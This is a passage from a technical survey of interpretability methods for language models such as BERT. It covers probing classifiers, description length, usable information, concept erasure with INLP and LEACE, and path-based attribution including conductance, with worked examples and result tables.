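2. Alice sends the labels in the first block without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each one costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
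4. Alice encodes the next block using the probe's probabilities. A label costs one bit if the probe gave it a probability of 1/2, and three bits if it gave it 1/8.
5. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, $x$ and $y$ are the vectors and labels, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If the probe learns quickly from a few examples, the later blocks are cheap. A probe that ends with the same accuracy but needs far more examples gives a longer code.

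Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which counts the probe's weights directly in the description length and removes unnecessary units. The probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On ELMo's layer 1, 55 and 35 units remained for part of speech, compared with 272 and 260 for the control task.

The table shows the online code length, in thousands of bits, for the same ELMo tasks. Encoding the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 thousand bits.

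| Layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, control task | Code length, part of speech | Code length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags need a much longer code. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was misleading for eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

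Part-of-speech labels have a shorter code at layer 1 than at layer 2, so description length reverses the ranking by selectivity. Description length also separates the layers more clearly than accuracy, since a different random seed can change which layer is more accurate. But the control task also has a shorter code at layer 1. Word identity is easier to extract there, so Hewitt and Liang's explanation for layer 1's lead could still be correct.

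Fayyaz and colleagues applied the online code to each layer of BERT-base for dependencies, entities, semantic roles, coreference and relation classification. They reported compression, the length of the code without a probe divided by its length with one. Compression started low, was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the last. BERT's middle layers therefore do best even when the measure accounts for how hard the information is to extract.

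Compression is less suitable for comparing tasks, because it depends partly on how many labels a task has. The best compression was 13.94 for semantic roles and 4.58 for coreference, although F1 was about 91 for both. Before compression, a coreference label takes one bit because there are two options, while a semantic role takes about six bits if there are 66 options, as in Voita and Titov's data. After compression, a coreference label takes about 0.22 bits and a semantic role about 0.43.

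Description length also depends on choices about the probe. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that the number of bits needed to encode a probe's weights depends on which weights the researcher treats as likely in advance, a choice that can favour one probe over another. The online code avoids that choice but still depends on the probe's design and training. The variational and online codes usually give consistent results. For entities and relation classification in ELMo, however, the variational code is shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2, while the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2.

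### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) change the definition of information itself. Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Usable information assumes one who can choose only from a fixed family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is that of the best predictor in the family:

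$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \text{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the correct label, and $\varnothing$ means the predictor receives no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

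With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text, but a reader who can't break the code learns the topic only after decryption.

Usable information can similarly rise from one layer to the next. Suppose a layer outputs a vector with two entries, $a$ and $b$, each independently 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is 1 when they differ. The vector determines the label, so their mutual information is one bit. But no linear probe can reduce the average uncertainty about the label below one bit, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer also outputs the product $ab$, a linear probe can compute the label as $a + b - 2ab$, and the usable information rises to one bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via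 Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

On this account, a claim about the information in a layer must specify the probe's design. For example, layer 6 can have more usable information for linear probes than layer 2, even if a larger probe finds no difference. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept Pimentel and colleagues' mathematics but conclude that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information. They point out that giving every sentence a unique number would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does but be far less useful.

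Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the allowed family, which a trained probe only approximates. Unlike description length, it doesn't reflect how many examples the probe needs.

### Removing what the word alone explains

Hewitt and colleagues used this theory to revisit the question about ELMo's layers. The usual comparison subtracts the probe score at layer 0 from the probe score at a higher layer. If the higher layer distinguishes the noun "love" from the verb "love" but has lost some information about word identity, that loss can lower its score and hide the improvement.

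Conditional probing avoids this by giving both probes the layer-0 vector. One probe also receives the higher layer's vector, and the other receives zeros in its place. The difference between their scores measures the information the higher layer adds to layer 0, without penalizing it for information it has lost.

The usual method subtracts the layer 0 score from each higher layer's score. By that measure, linear probes gain 0.20 bits about part of speech from ELMo's layer 1 and 0.16 from layer 2. With conditional probing, the gains are 0.22 and 0.20. Layer 1 still leads, but by half as much, so word identity explains part of its advantage over layer 2, as Hewitt and Liang suspected.

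Hewitt and colleagues then tested RoBERTa, a 12-layer model with BERT's basic design but a different training procedure. The usual subtraction showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information not available at layer 0 lasts into much later layers, and that the decline mainly affects information the word alone provides. The differences between layers also shrank for dependency labels, but the results for entities and sentiment hardly changed. A falling part-of-speech curve may therefore mean that a model is losing information about individual words while information about their grammatical context remains readable.

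### Simple or complex probes?

Always choosing the simplest probe leads to absurd results. *Pareto Probing* compared BERT with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position assigned to the word and 0 everywhere else. When the probe has to be very simple, one-hot vectors usually beat BERT at tagging parts of speech and labelling grammatical relations, because such a probe can use little more than word identity, which one-hot vectors provide directly. Choosing only for accuracy is also a problem, because probing then becomes ordinary work on building a better tagger.

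*Pareto Probing* therefore recommends training probes of many sizes and plotting accuracy against complexity. It measures complexity by the size of the probe's weights or by how well the probe can memorise shuffled labels. One set of vectors is better than another if it allows higher accuracy at every level of complexity. Even so, fastText sometimes did better than BERT on the two simple tasks. The paper attributes this to the tasks, which can mostly be solved from the word alone. When the probes had to produce a full dependency parse, BERT and similar models did far better than context-free vectors.

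The approaches differ in how they interpret a rise in a layer curve and in which probe they recommend.

| Approach | What a rise from one layer to the next means | Recommended probe |
|---|---|---|
| Control tasks | The property is clearer, or the word is easier to recognise | A selective one, often linear |
| Mutual information | At one position, more information or a closer estimate of it; over all positions, only a closer estimate | The most accurate one |
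| Description length (the code gets shorter) | The probe needs fewer examples or a simpler rule | Any reasonable design, with its cost included |
| Usable information | Predictors in the chosen family can do more with the vectors | One that matches a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property |
| Pareto probing | Better accuracy for the same complexity | A range from simple to complex |

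On any of these readings, a probe's score can peak well after the layers where most of the improvement happens, as it does for part of speech in BERT. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann propose measuring each layer's gain over the previous layer instead of looking for the best layer.

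## Does BERT use what a probe can read from a layer?

BERT uses part of what probes can decode from its layers. Experiments that alter its hidden states show that information about part of speech and grammatical number affects which words BERT predicts. This information often has its largest effect in different layers from the ones where probes score best.

### Properties that cannot help a model

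Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data in which a certain property could not help with the task, then probed the models for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help a model choose among the three answers. They built two more datasets the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

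For comparison, they trained the same models on the same number of pairs from the full collection, in which tense and number vary. They then trained probes on the sentence vectors. The words that reveal the answer differed between the probes' training and test data, so memorising those words could not help. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of the models, a recurrent network that averages its hidden states. Guessing would score 50%.

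| Property | Property varied in the model's training data | Property was constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across all four model designs, keeping a property constant never cost the probe more than 2.6 points.

Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues initialized the word vectors randomly, the tense score of the same network, trained on the full collection, fell from 82.5 to 61.4. The probes still stayed above chance, and keeping tense constant still made little difference. In an artificial task where only the first letter of a string mattered, probes could detect a letter "c" that the researchers had inserted at random. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information.

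These results show that a model can encode a property it never needed, but none of the models was a Transformer, so the results don't show which properties BERT leaves unused.

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama 3 models to rank passages by how closely their rhetorical structure matched that of a given passage. Probes scored 0.93 out of 1, while the models' own answers scored only 0.17 to 0.18. But ranking the passages by their distance in the text scored 0.98, so the probes may have been reading little more than position.

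### Removing a property from the hidden states

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested BERT-base by removing properties from its hidden states:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on from every hidden state.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
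4. Pass the altered hidden states through the rest of BERT and compare its word predictions with the original ones.

The first three steps are a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. If a classifier has a single weight vector $\theta$, step 2 changes a hidden state $h$ to

$$h' = h - \frac{\theta^\top h}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

For example, if $h = (3, 1)$ and $\theta = (1, 1)$, then $h' = (3, 1) - 2(1, 1) = (1, -1)$. After this step, $\theta^\top h' = 0$ for every hidden state, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

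Almost any change to the hidden states could make BERT's predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. In a second check, they attached the correct label to each altered vector and trained the part of the model above it to use the labels. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property may be enough to explain the original drop in accuracy.

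The table shows the results for masked words when the removal was done at the last layer. Without removal, BERT predicted 57.0% of the words correctly in the data for the first three properties and 57.7% in the data for the others.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal | With labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20.5 |
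| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 | 59.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 | 66.5 |
| Entity type | 90.7 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 | 60.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 60.8 |

Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's performance far more than removing random directions did. Removing phrase boundaries lowered it by at most 1.5 points, even though probes could decode them with more than 83% accuracy. The dependency result is uninformative because 820 removals are more than enough to erase a vector with 768 entries.

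When the words were left unmasked, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of removing it (p = 0.87). This test is weak because it covers only six properties and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738. Still, the phrase boundaries clearly show that a probe can decode information that BERT's output doesn't depend on.

Part of speech also mattered much more for some words than for others. Removing it cut BERT's accuracy from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT then often replaced grammatical words with nouns or verbs, for example "rotate" instead of "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, such replacements rose from 200 to 3,982.

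### Effects at different layers

Elazar and colleagues next removed properties from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. For masked words, removing part of speech had its largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12, removing entity type at layer 4, and removing phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. For visible words, removing part of speech or entity type had the largest effect at layer 11, with drops of 41 and 31 points respectively.

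The pipeline claim comes from probes on visible words and puts part of speech at the lowest layers. Elazar and colleagues go too far in arguing that their own results show which layers are responsible for processing a property. A large effect at layer 11 shows that BERT's output depends on information passing through that layer, but an earlier layer may have computed that information.

A small effect at a low layer is also ambiguous, because later layers may restore the property. To test this, Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one layer and trained new probes on the layers above. When the words were visible, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 points after a removal from one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after a removal from a higher layer. When the words were masked, removal at layer 2 left probes on later layers scoring only 33% to 42%, not far above the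 32% they could get by always choosing the most common tag.

Word identity is a likely reason for the difference. If a hidden state still identifies the word "the", later layers can infer that it is a determiner, but a mask token doesn't identify the word it replaces.

### Grammatical number, from noun to verb

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied INLP to subject-verb agreement. Agreement suits this test because BERT needs information about number to choose reliably between "is" and "are". The researchers removed that information from a single layer, either at the subject noun or at the masked verb, and measured how far BERT's agreement accuracy fell. The table gives the drop in percentage points.

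| Layer | Number removed at the noun | Number removed at the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

From layer 1 upwards, removing equally many random directions never cost more than one point.

These averages suggest that, in the farmer sentence, BERT still relies on the number at "farmer" at layer 4 but relies on the number at the mask by layer 10. Probes could read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, including the last four, where removing it from the noun had no effect. They could also read almost all the number information at the mask by about layer 7, although removing it there did no harm until layer 9. At layer 8, BERT apparently holds the number in more than one place, so removing it from either the noun or the mask alone does little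 harm.

Lasri and colleagues conclude that information about grammatical number passes from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8. This fits the results of Jawahar and colleagues, whose agreement probes improved greatly between layers 4 and 8.

To test whether the mask gets grammatical number directly from the noun, Lasri and colleagues set selected attention weights to zero. Blocking the mask's attention to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10 points at most, and blocking it across layers 6 to 10 had nearly the full effect. Blocking every token's attention to the noun lowered accuracy by up to 40 points, with the largest drop when they blocked layers 2 to 8. Blocking either kind of attention in a single layer had almost no effect. They infer that most of the number information reaches the mask through other words. However, blocking every token's attention to the noun stops everything that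 attention carries from it, so some of the 40-point drop may reflect the loss of other information.

BERT also seems to represent number differently for nouns and verbs. Removing the directions Lasri and colleagues found for verbs at the noun did no harm, and removing the noun directions at the mask had little effect. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could also read the number of masked verbs, but removing the directions it found hardly affected BERT's choice of verb. A probe can therefore accurately predict a property from one pattern while the model relies on another.

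### What else does the removal change?

All these conclusions depend on INLP removing the intended property and little else. Critics doubt this because a probe can learn from features that merely occur together with the property. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) designed a setup that made it as easy as possible for a probe to learn only the property's own features, but the probe still gave some weight to other features. If BERT relies on one of those, removing the probe's directions could hurt BERT's predictions even if BERT never uses the property itself.

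Comparing the results with random removal doesn't rule this out. Removing random directions measures the average damage from a removal of the same size, but those directions are unlikely to coincide with a particular useful feature. Restoring the labels doesn't rule it out either. With the 12 part-of-speech tags restored, BERT predicted 66.5% of masked words correctly, compared with 57.0% originally, because the labels added new information about the hidden words. Correct labels can therefore compensate for damage that has other causes, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge.

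Lasri and colleagues answer this objection better, because removing dozens of directions they had found for the wrong type of word had little effect. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for their results, though the directions for the right type of word may still carry some other feature along with number.

INLP may also remove too little. It prevents linear classifiers from reading a property, but BERT's layers are nonlinear and may recover the property from what remains. If a removal has no effect, BERT may not use the property, or it may use a form that INLP missed.

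Another objection is that an altered hidden state without number may match no possible input. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, point out that no English noun has its number "nullified". BERT's reaction to such a state may therefore reveal little about how it handles real sentences.

### Erasing only what a linear classifier can read

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) addressed the problem of removing too much. They proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, the hidden states have the same average for every label. The "if" direction follows from the convexity of the usual training losses. Because of it, a linear classifier's average loss on the vectors with a given label is at least its loss on their average vector. If that average is the same for every label, making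 the same prediction for every vector does at least as well.

Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the hidden states:

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \text{E}[h])$$

Here $\text{E}[h]$ is the average hidden state. The matrix $W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the labels, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. To erase part of speech, which had 18 tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's hidden states. INLP removed 360 and still left some part-of-speech information readable.

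An invented example shows what this guarantee leaves out. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is −1, −1 and 2 for three singular nouns, and 0 for three plural ones. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would change nothing, but a non-linear classifier could separate them perfectly by checking whether the entry is zero. Even the entry's raw value helps tell them apart, since the plural noun has the higher value in two out of three singular-plural pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise notes that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal.

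Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on each layer of BERT-base, with the words left unmasked. LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. The LEACE result agrees with Elazar and colleagues' peak at layer 11 but differs from the results of Liu and colleagues, whose part-of-speech probes did best at layer 6.

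Because LEACE does so little damage, it can also erase a property from every layer in turn, which keeps later layers from restoring it in linear form. Belrose and colleagues did this with part of speech in several newer language models, though not in BERT. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, erasing part of speech raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relies on part of speech or something closely tied to it.

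*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) is the best recent check on BERT itself. It repeats three of Elazar and colleagues' tests with different removal methods. The table gives the percentage of masked words that BERT predicted correctly after removal. Before any removal, it predicted 57.0% correctly.

| Property | INLP | Equally many random directions | LEACE | Equally many random directions |
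|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 17.0 | 9.2 | 48.2 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.9 | 4.7 | 37.6 | 56.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 33.3 | 54.3 | 50.4 | 56.7 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so it provided no evidence that BERT uses them. LEACE did more damage than random removal for all three. A simpler method that removes the differences between the groups' averages gave similar results. BERT therefore seems to use these properties, but much less than the INLP results suggested. For the 12 part-of-speech tags, the loss was 6.5 points with LEACE and 23.7 with INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run but say further runs gave similar results.

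LEACE can leave non-linear traces of a property in a layer, and BERT may still use them. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a property from every non-linear classifier without damaging other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. A drop in accuracy after LEACE is therefore stronger evidence that BERT uses the property than unchanged accuracy is that it doesn't.

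### Changing a property instead of removing it

A researcher can switch a noun's number from singular to plural instead of removing it. The altered hidden state then at least corresponds to a possible sentence. Canby and colleagues compared the two approaches on subject-verb agreement in BERT by altering the hidden state at the mask.

They used separate probes to judge each method. Completeness measures how fully the method changed or removed the subject's number, and selectivity measures how well it preserved the number of another noun in the sentence. Reliability combines the two:

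$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times \text{completeness} \times \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}}$$

The table shows the results at layer 12, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removes number) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep (switches number) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (switches number with a non-linear probe) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

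AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the hidden state across their boundary. At most settings, this cut BERT's agreement accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero. BERT was choosing the verb form that matched the altered grammatical number, which is stronger evidence that BERT uses this information than a general loss of accuracy would be.

INLP's low completeness may partly result from how it was measured. The probes used to judge it were never trained on hidden states without number information, so their predictions may not show how much of that information was left. Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is the idea of a nullified hidden state, whichever method produces it.

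No method was reliable at every layer. Using a non-linear probe to switch number worked best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep worked best in layers 10 to 12. If a method has a larger effect at layer 11 than at layer 4, BERT may rely more on the property at layer 11, or the method may work better there.

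## Why can scoring layers one at a time miss the route information takes?

Layer-by-layer scores can show where BERT holds information, but not how the information got there. Lu and colleagues use the term "layer-based" for both probes and attribution methods. Probes measure whether a property can be decoded from a layer's hidden states. Their scores depend only on those states, not on the connections between them, so they can't trace a route. Attribution methods estimate how much each component contributes to the model's output, often from derivatives, and rank the components within each layer. Their scores do depend on the connections, but each score adds together all the routes through a component, so it doesn't show which one the information took.

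### Finding a property without its route

Suppose that, in the farmer sentence, the singular number reaches the mask at layer 8, and probes could already detect it at both "farmer" and "that" in layer 7. An attention head could have copied it from either word. The hidden states could be identical in both cases, and then every probe score would be too, so training more probes wouldn't show which word it came from. Lasri and colleagues had to block attention between particular words to test such routes.

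A high score at layer 8 can also come from a property that skip connections copied from lower layers. Li and Subramani found signs of this in BERT and several newer models. They compared probes on attention outputs with probes on the full hidden states, which also contain what the skip connections carry. In the middle layers, probes identified a word's lemma with an accuracy of about 0.2 to 0.4 from the attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 from the hidden states. For inflection, the attention outputs gave 0.7 to 1.0, but the hidden states still did better. Attention in those layers therefore seems to supply little of the information about word identity. The comparison can't show how much of the rest comes from copying rather than from the feed-forward networks, because the hidden states contain both.

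Measuring each layer's gain over the layer below, as Kunz and Kuhlmann propose, removes most of the credit a layer would get for copying information from the layer below. But a gain at the mask doesn't identify which word the information came from. A layer that discards a property and computes it again can also show a gain of zero.

### Averages that hide different routes

A layer's score usually averages over many words and sentences, which can hide the movement of information between words. Lasri and colleagues removed grammatical number at the noun and at the masked verb, and measured the drop in accuracy for each. If they had averaged the two drops, layers 4 and 10 would both have scored 14.5 points, and the scores would not have shown that number information moves from the noun to the verb.

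Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured a similar problem in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They scored edges, the connections from one component to another, on a task in which the model must choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. Adding up an edge's scores over all token positions can cause two errors. Scores of +50 and −50 at two positions would cancel to zero, and an edge that scores 10 at each of 20 positions would total 200 and outrank an edge that scores 100 at just one.

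Haklay and colleagues measured each error by comparing a ranking affected by it with one that was not. In both comparisons, the rankings disagreed on about 17% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings made the same way from different samples of sentences disagreed on only about 4%. On another task, completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", scoring each position separately let them reproduce the model's behaviour about equally well with far fewer edges.

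Averaging scores over sentences can also hide routes. If a model sends information through one pair of components for half the sentences and through another pair for the rest, all four components can get the same average score. A model that uses both pairs for every sentence could produce the same scores.

### Why a node score adds up many paths

Attribution methods treat a network as a graph. The nodes are the values that the network computes, such as hidden states, and an edge links each value to those computed directly from it. Each edge has a derivative, which measures how fast the second value changes as the first one changes. For a source $s$ and a target $t$,

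$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial s} = \sum_{p\,:\,s \to t}\;\prod_{(j,k) \in p} \frac{\partial k}{\partial j}$$

This formula multiplies the derivatives along each path $p$ and adds the products for all the paths. Hidden states are vectors, so the derivatives between them are matrices, but the same rule applies. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, trace the formula to Bauer (1974).

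One of Du and colleagues' examples is the function $f(x, y) = e^x + (x - y)y$, in which $y$ affects the output by two paths. The $y$ outside the brackets contributes $x - y$ to the derivative with respect to $y$, and the $y$ inside contributes $-y$, so the derivative is $x - 2y$. At $x = 2$ and $y = 1$, the two paths contribute 1 and −1, and the derivative is zero.

BERT has far too many paths to list. If the nodes are hidden states, a path from "farmer" at layer 0 to the mask at layer 12 can pass through any of the eleven positions at each of the eleven layers between. That gives $11^{11}$ paths, or about 285 billion. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives, combines paths that share edges, so it can sum over all of them without listing each one. Du and colleagues point out that the resulting derivative doesn't show how the paths are structured, including whether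 a few of them dominate.

The same rule gives the score of a single node $a$. Every path through $a$ consists of a route from $s$ to $a$ and a route from $a$ to $t$, and any of the former can join any of the latter. If $I(p)$ is the product of the derivatives along path $p$, then

$$N(a) = \sum_{p \ni a} I(p) = \frac{\partial a}{\partial s} \cdot \frac{\partial t}{\partial a}$$

Path influence is the average of $I(p)$ over a chosen set of inputs. After averaging, a node's score is still the sum of the influences of its paths.

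With two layers of nodes between $s$ and $t$, each path goes through one node $a_i$ and one node $b_j$. The path influences then form a table, and the node scores are its row and column totals:

$$N(a_i) = \sum_j I(a_i, b_j), \qquad N(b_j) = \sum_i I(a_i, b_j)$$

Statisticians call such totals marginals. They don't determine the entries of the table, so they can't show which nodes work together.

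### When the best nodes don't form the best path

Consider a small linear network:

$$a_1 = s, \quad a_2 = s, \quad b_1 = 2a_1 + 4a_2, \quad b_2 = 5a_1, \quad t = b_1 + b_2$$

Its output is $t = 11s$, and its path influences are as follows.

| | Through $b_1$ | Through $b_2$ | Node score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through $a_1$ | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Through $a_2$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Node score | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Picking the highest-scoring node in each layer gives $a_1$ (7) and $b_1$ (6), but the path through both carries only 2 of the total 11. The strongest path, through $a_1$ and $b_2$, carries 5. Most of $b_1$'s score comes from $a_2$, which the layer-by-layer choice leaves out. A search that chose $a_1$ and then compared only the paths through $a_1$ would have picked $b_2$.

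Ablation confirms the difference in this network. Setting every node except $a_1$ and $b_1$ to zero reduces the output from $11s$ to $2s$, while keeping only $a_1$ and $b_2$ leaves $5s$. In a real model, the two kinds of measurement may not agree this closely. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that contributions along different paths add up for a locally linear quantity, but that ablation isn't linear. Removing one component changes what the remaining ones compute.

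The node scores alone cannot identify the strongest path. Suppose the paths through $a_1$ carried 6 to $b_1$ and 1 to $b_2$, and those through $a_2$ carried 0 to $b_1$ and 4 to $b_2$. All four node scores would be the same as before, but the strongest path would now run through $a_1$ and $b_1$. For the eleven tokens of the farmer sentence, two neighbouring layers of BERT have only 22 node scores for 121 combinations of positions.

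Selecting nodes can also make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose a researcher selects only the paths from $a_1$ to $b_2$ and from $a_2$ to $b_1$, which together carry 9. If the test keeps every edge leaving the selected nodes, it also restores the path from $a_1$ to $b_1$, and the output is the full 11 instead of 9.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token, on a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the sequence. Keeping every edge that leaves the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

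The same study shows that a traced route may be only one of several that serve the same purpose. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 subnetworks from five models, using common or rare tokens as input and repeating each search three times. The subnetworks contained different edges, but edges that the search selected only for rare tokens, for example, generally helped with common ones too.

### Influences that cancel

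A node can score zero even if strong paths run through it. Suppose the original network had a third node, $a_3 = s$, with a path of +3 through $b_1$ and a path of −3 through $b_2$. Its score would be $3 - 3 = 0$, which correctly reflects that removing $a_3$ leaves the output at $11s$. But each path affects the output, since cutting only the edge to $b_1$ lowers it to $8s$ and cutting only the edge to $b_2$ raises it to $14s$.

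The new node also raises the score of $b_1$ in the next layer from 6 to 9 and lowers that of $b_2$ from 5 to 2, although the strongest path still runs through $b_2$. In the farmer sentence, a word could similarly push the prediction towards "is" by one route and towards "are" by another.

In real models, influences that almost cancel can also make an estimated score badly wrong. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies attribution patching, which uses derivatives to estimate how the output would change if a component had the value it takes on a different input. Suppose a component's direct effect on the output is +10 and its effect through later components is −9, for a total of 1. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, as −9.9, the estimated total falls to 0.1.

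Kramár and colleagues found signs of cancellation in important components that attribution patching had missed. Two of the worst cases had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. They address this by repeating the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the derivatives that pass through that layer's contribution, and averaging the absolute values of the results. Blocking one of two opposing influences prevents them from cancelling.

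Some node scores leave out indirect paths. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) notes that an attention head can be critical even if it contributes little directly to the output, because it shapes the queries or keys of a later head. For example, one head could mark "farmer" as the subject, and a later head could use the mark to find the word and copy its number to the verb. A score for direct contributions would give the first head little credit. The paper therefore also scores edges by dividing each later head's query, key and value inputs into shares from earlier components.

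### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced conductance, a node score that includes both direct and indirect paths. It builds on integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. The method compares the input $x$ with an uninformative baseline $x'$, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the derivatives along the way. If $F$ is the model's output, the conductance of a hidden unit $y$ is

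$$C(y) = \int_0^1 \left(\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\;d\alpha$$

where $i$ runs over the entries of the input. Both derivatives are those at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, which moves from the baseline to the input as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. The product inside the integral has the same two factors as $N(a)$, one for the way from the input to the unit and one for the way from the unit to the output. Lu and colleagues accordingly describe conductance as the influence of all the paths through exactly one chosen internal node. In the original small network, if $s$ moves from 0 to 1, the conductances of $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are 7, 4, 6 and 5, the same as their node scores.

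Conductance adds up derivatives along a line because a derivative at a single point can miss a unit's contribution. Suppose a hidden unit computes $y = 2x$ and the output is the smaller of $y$ and 1. At $x = 1$, a small change in $y$ doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero. But the output rose with $y$ as $x$ went from 0 to 0.5, so with a baseline of 0, the conductance is 1, the full change in the output.

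An earlier measure, internal influence, uses only the derivative of the output with respect to the unit. It leaves out how the unit depends on the input, so its score can have the wrong sign. If a unit computes $-x$ and the output equals the unit's value, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. Internal influence scores the unit +1, while conductance scores it −1.

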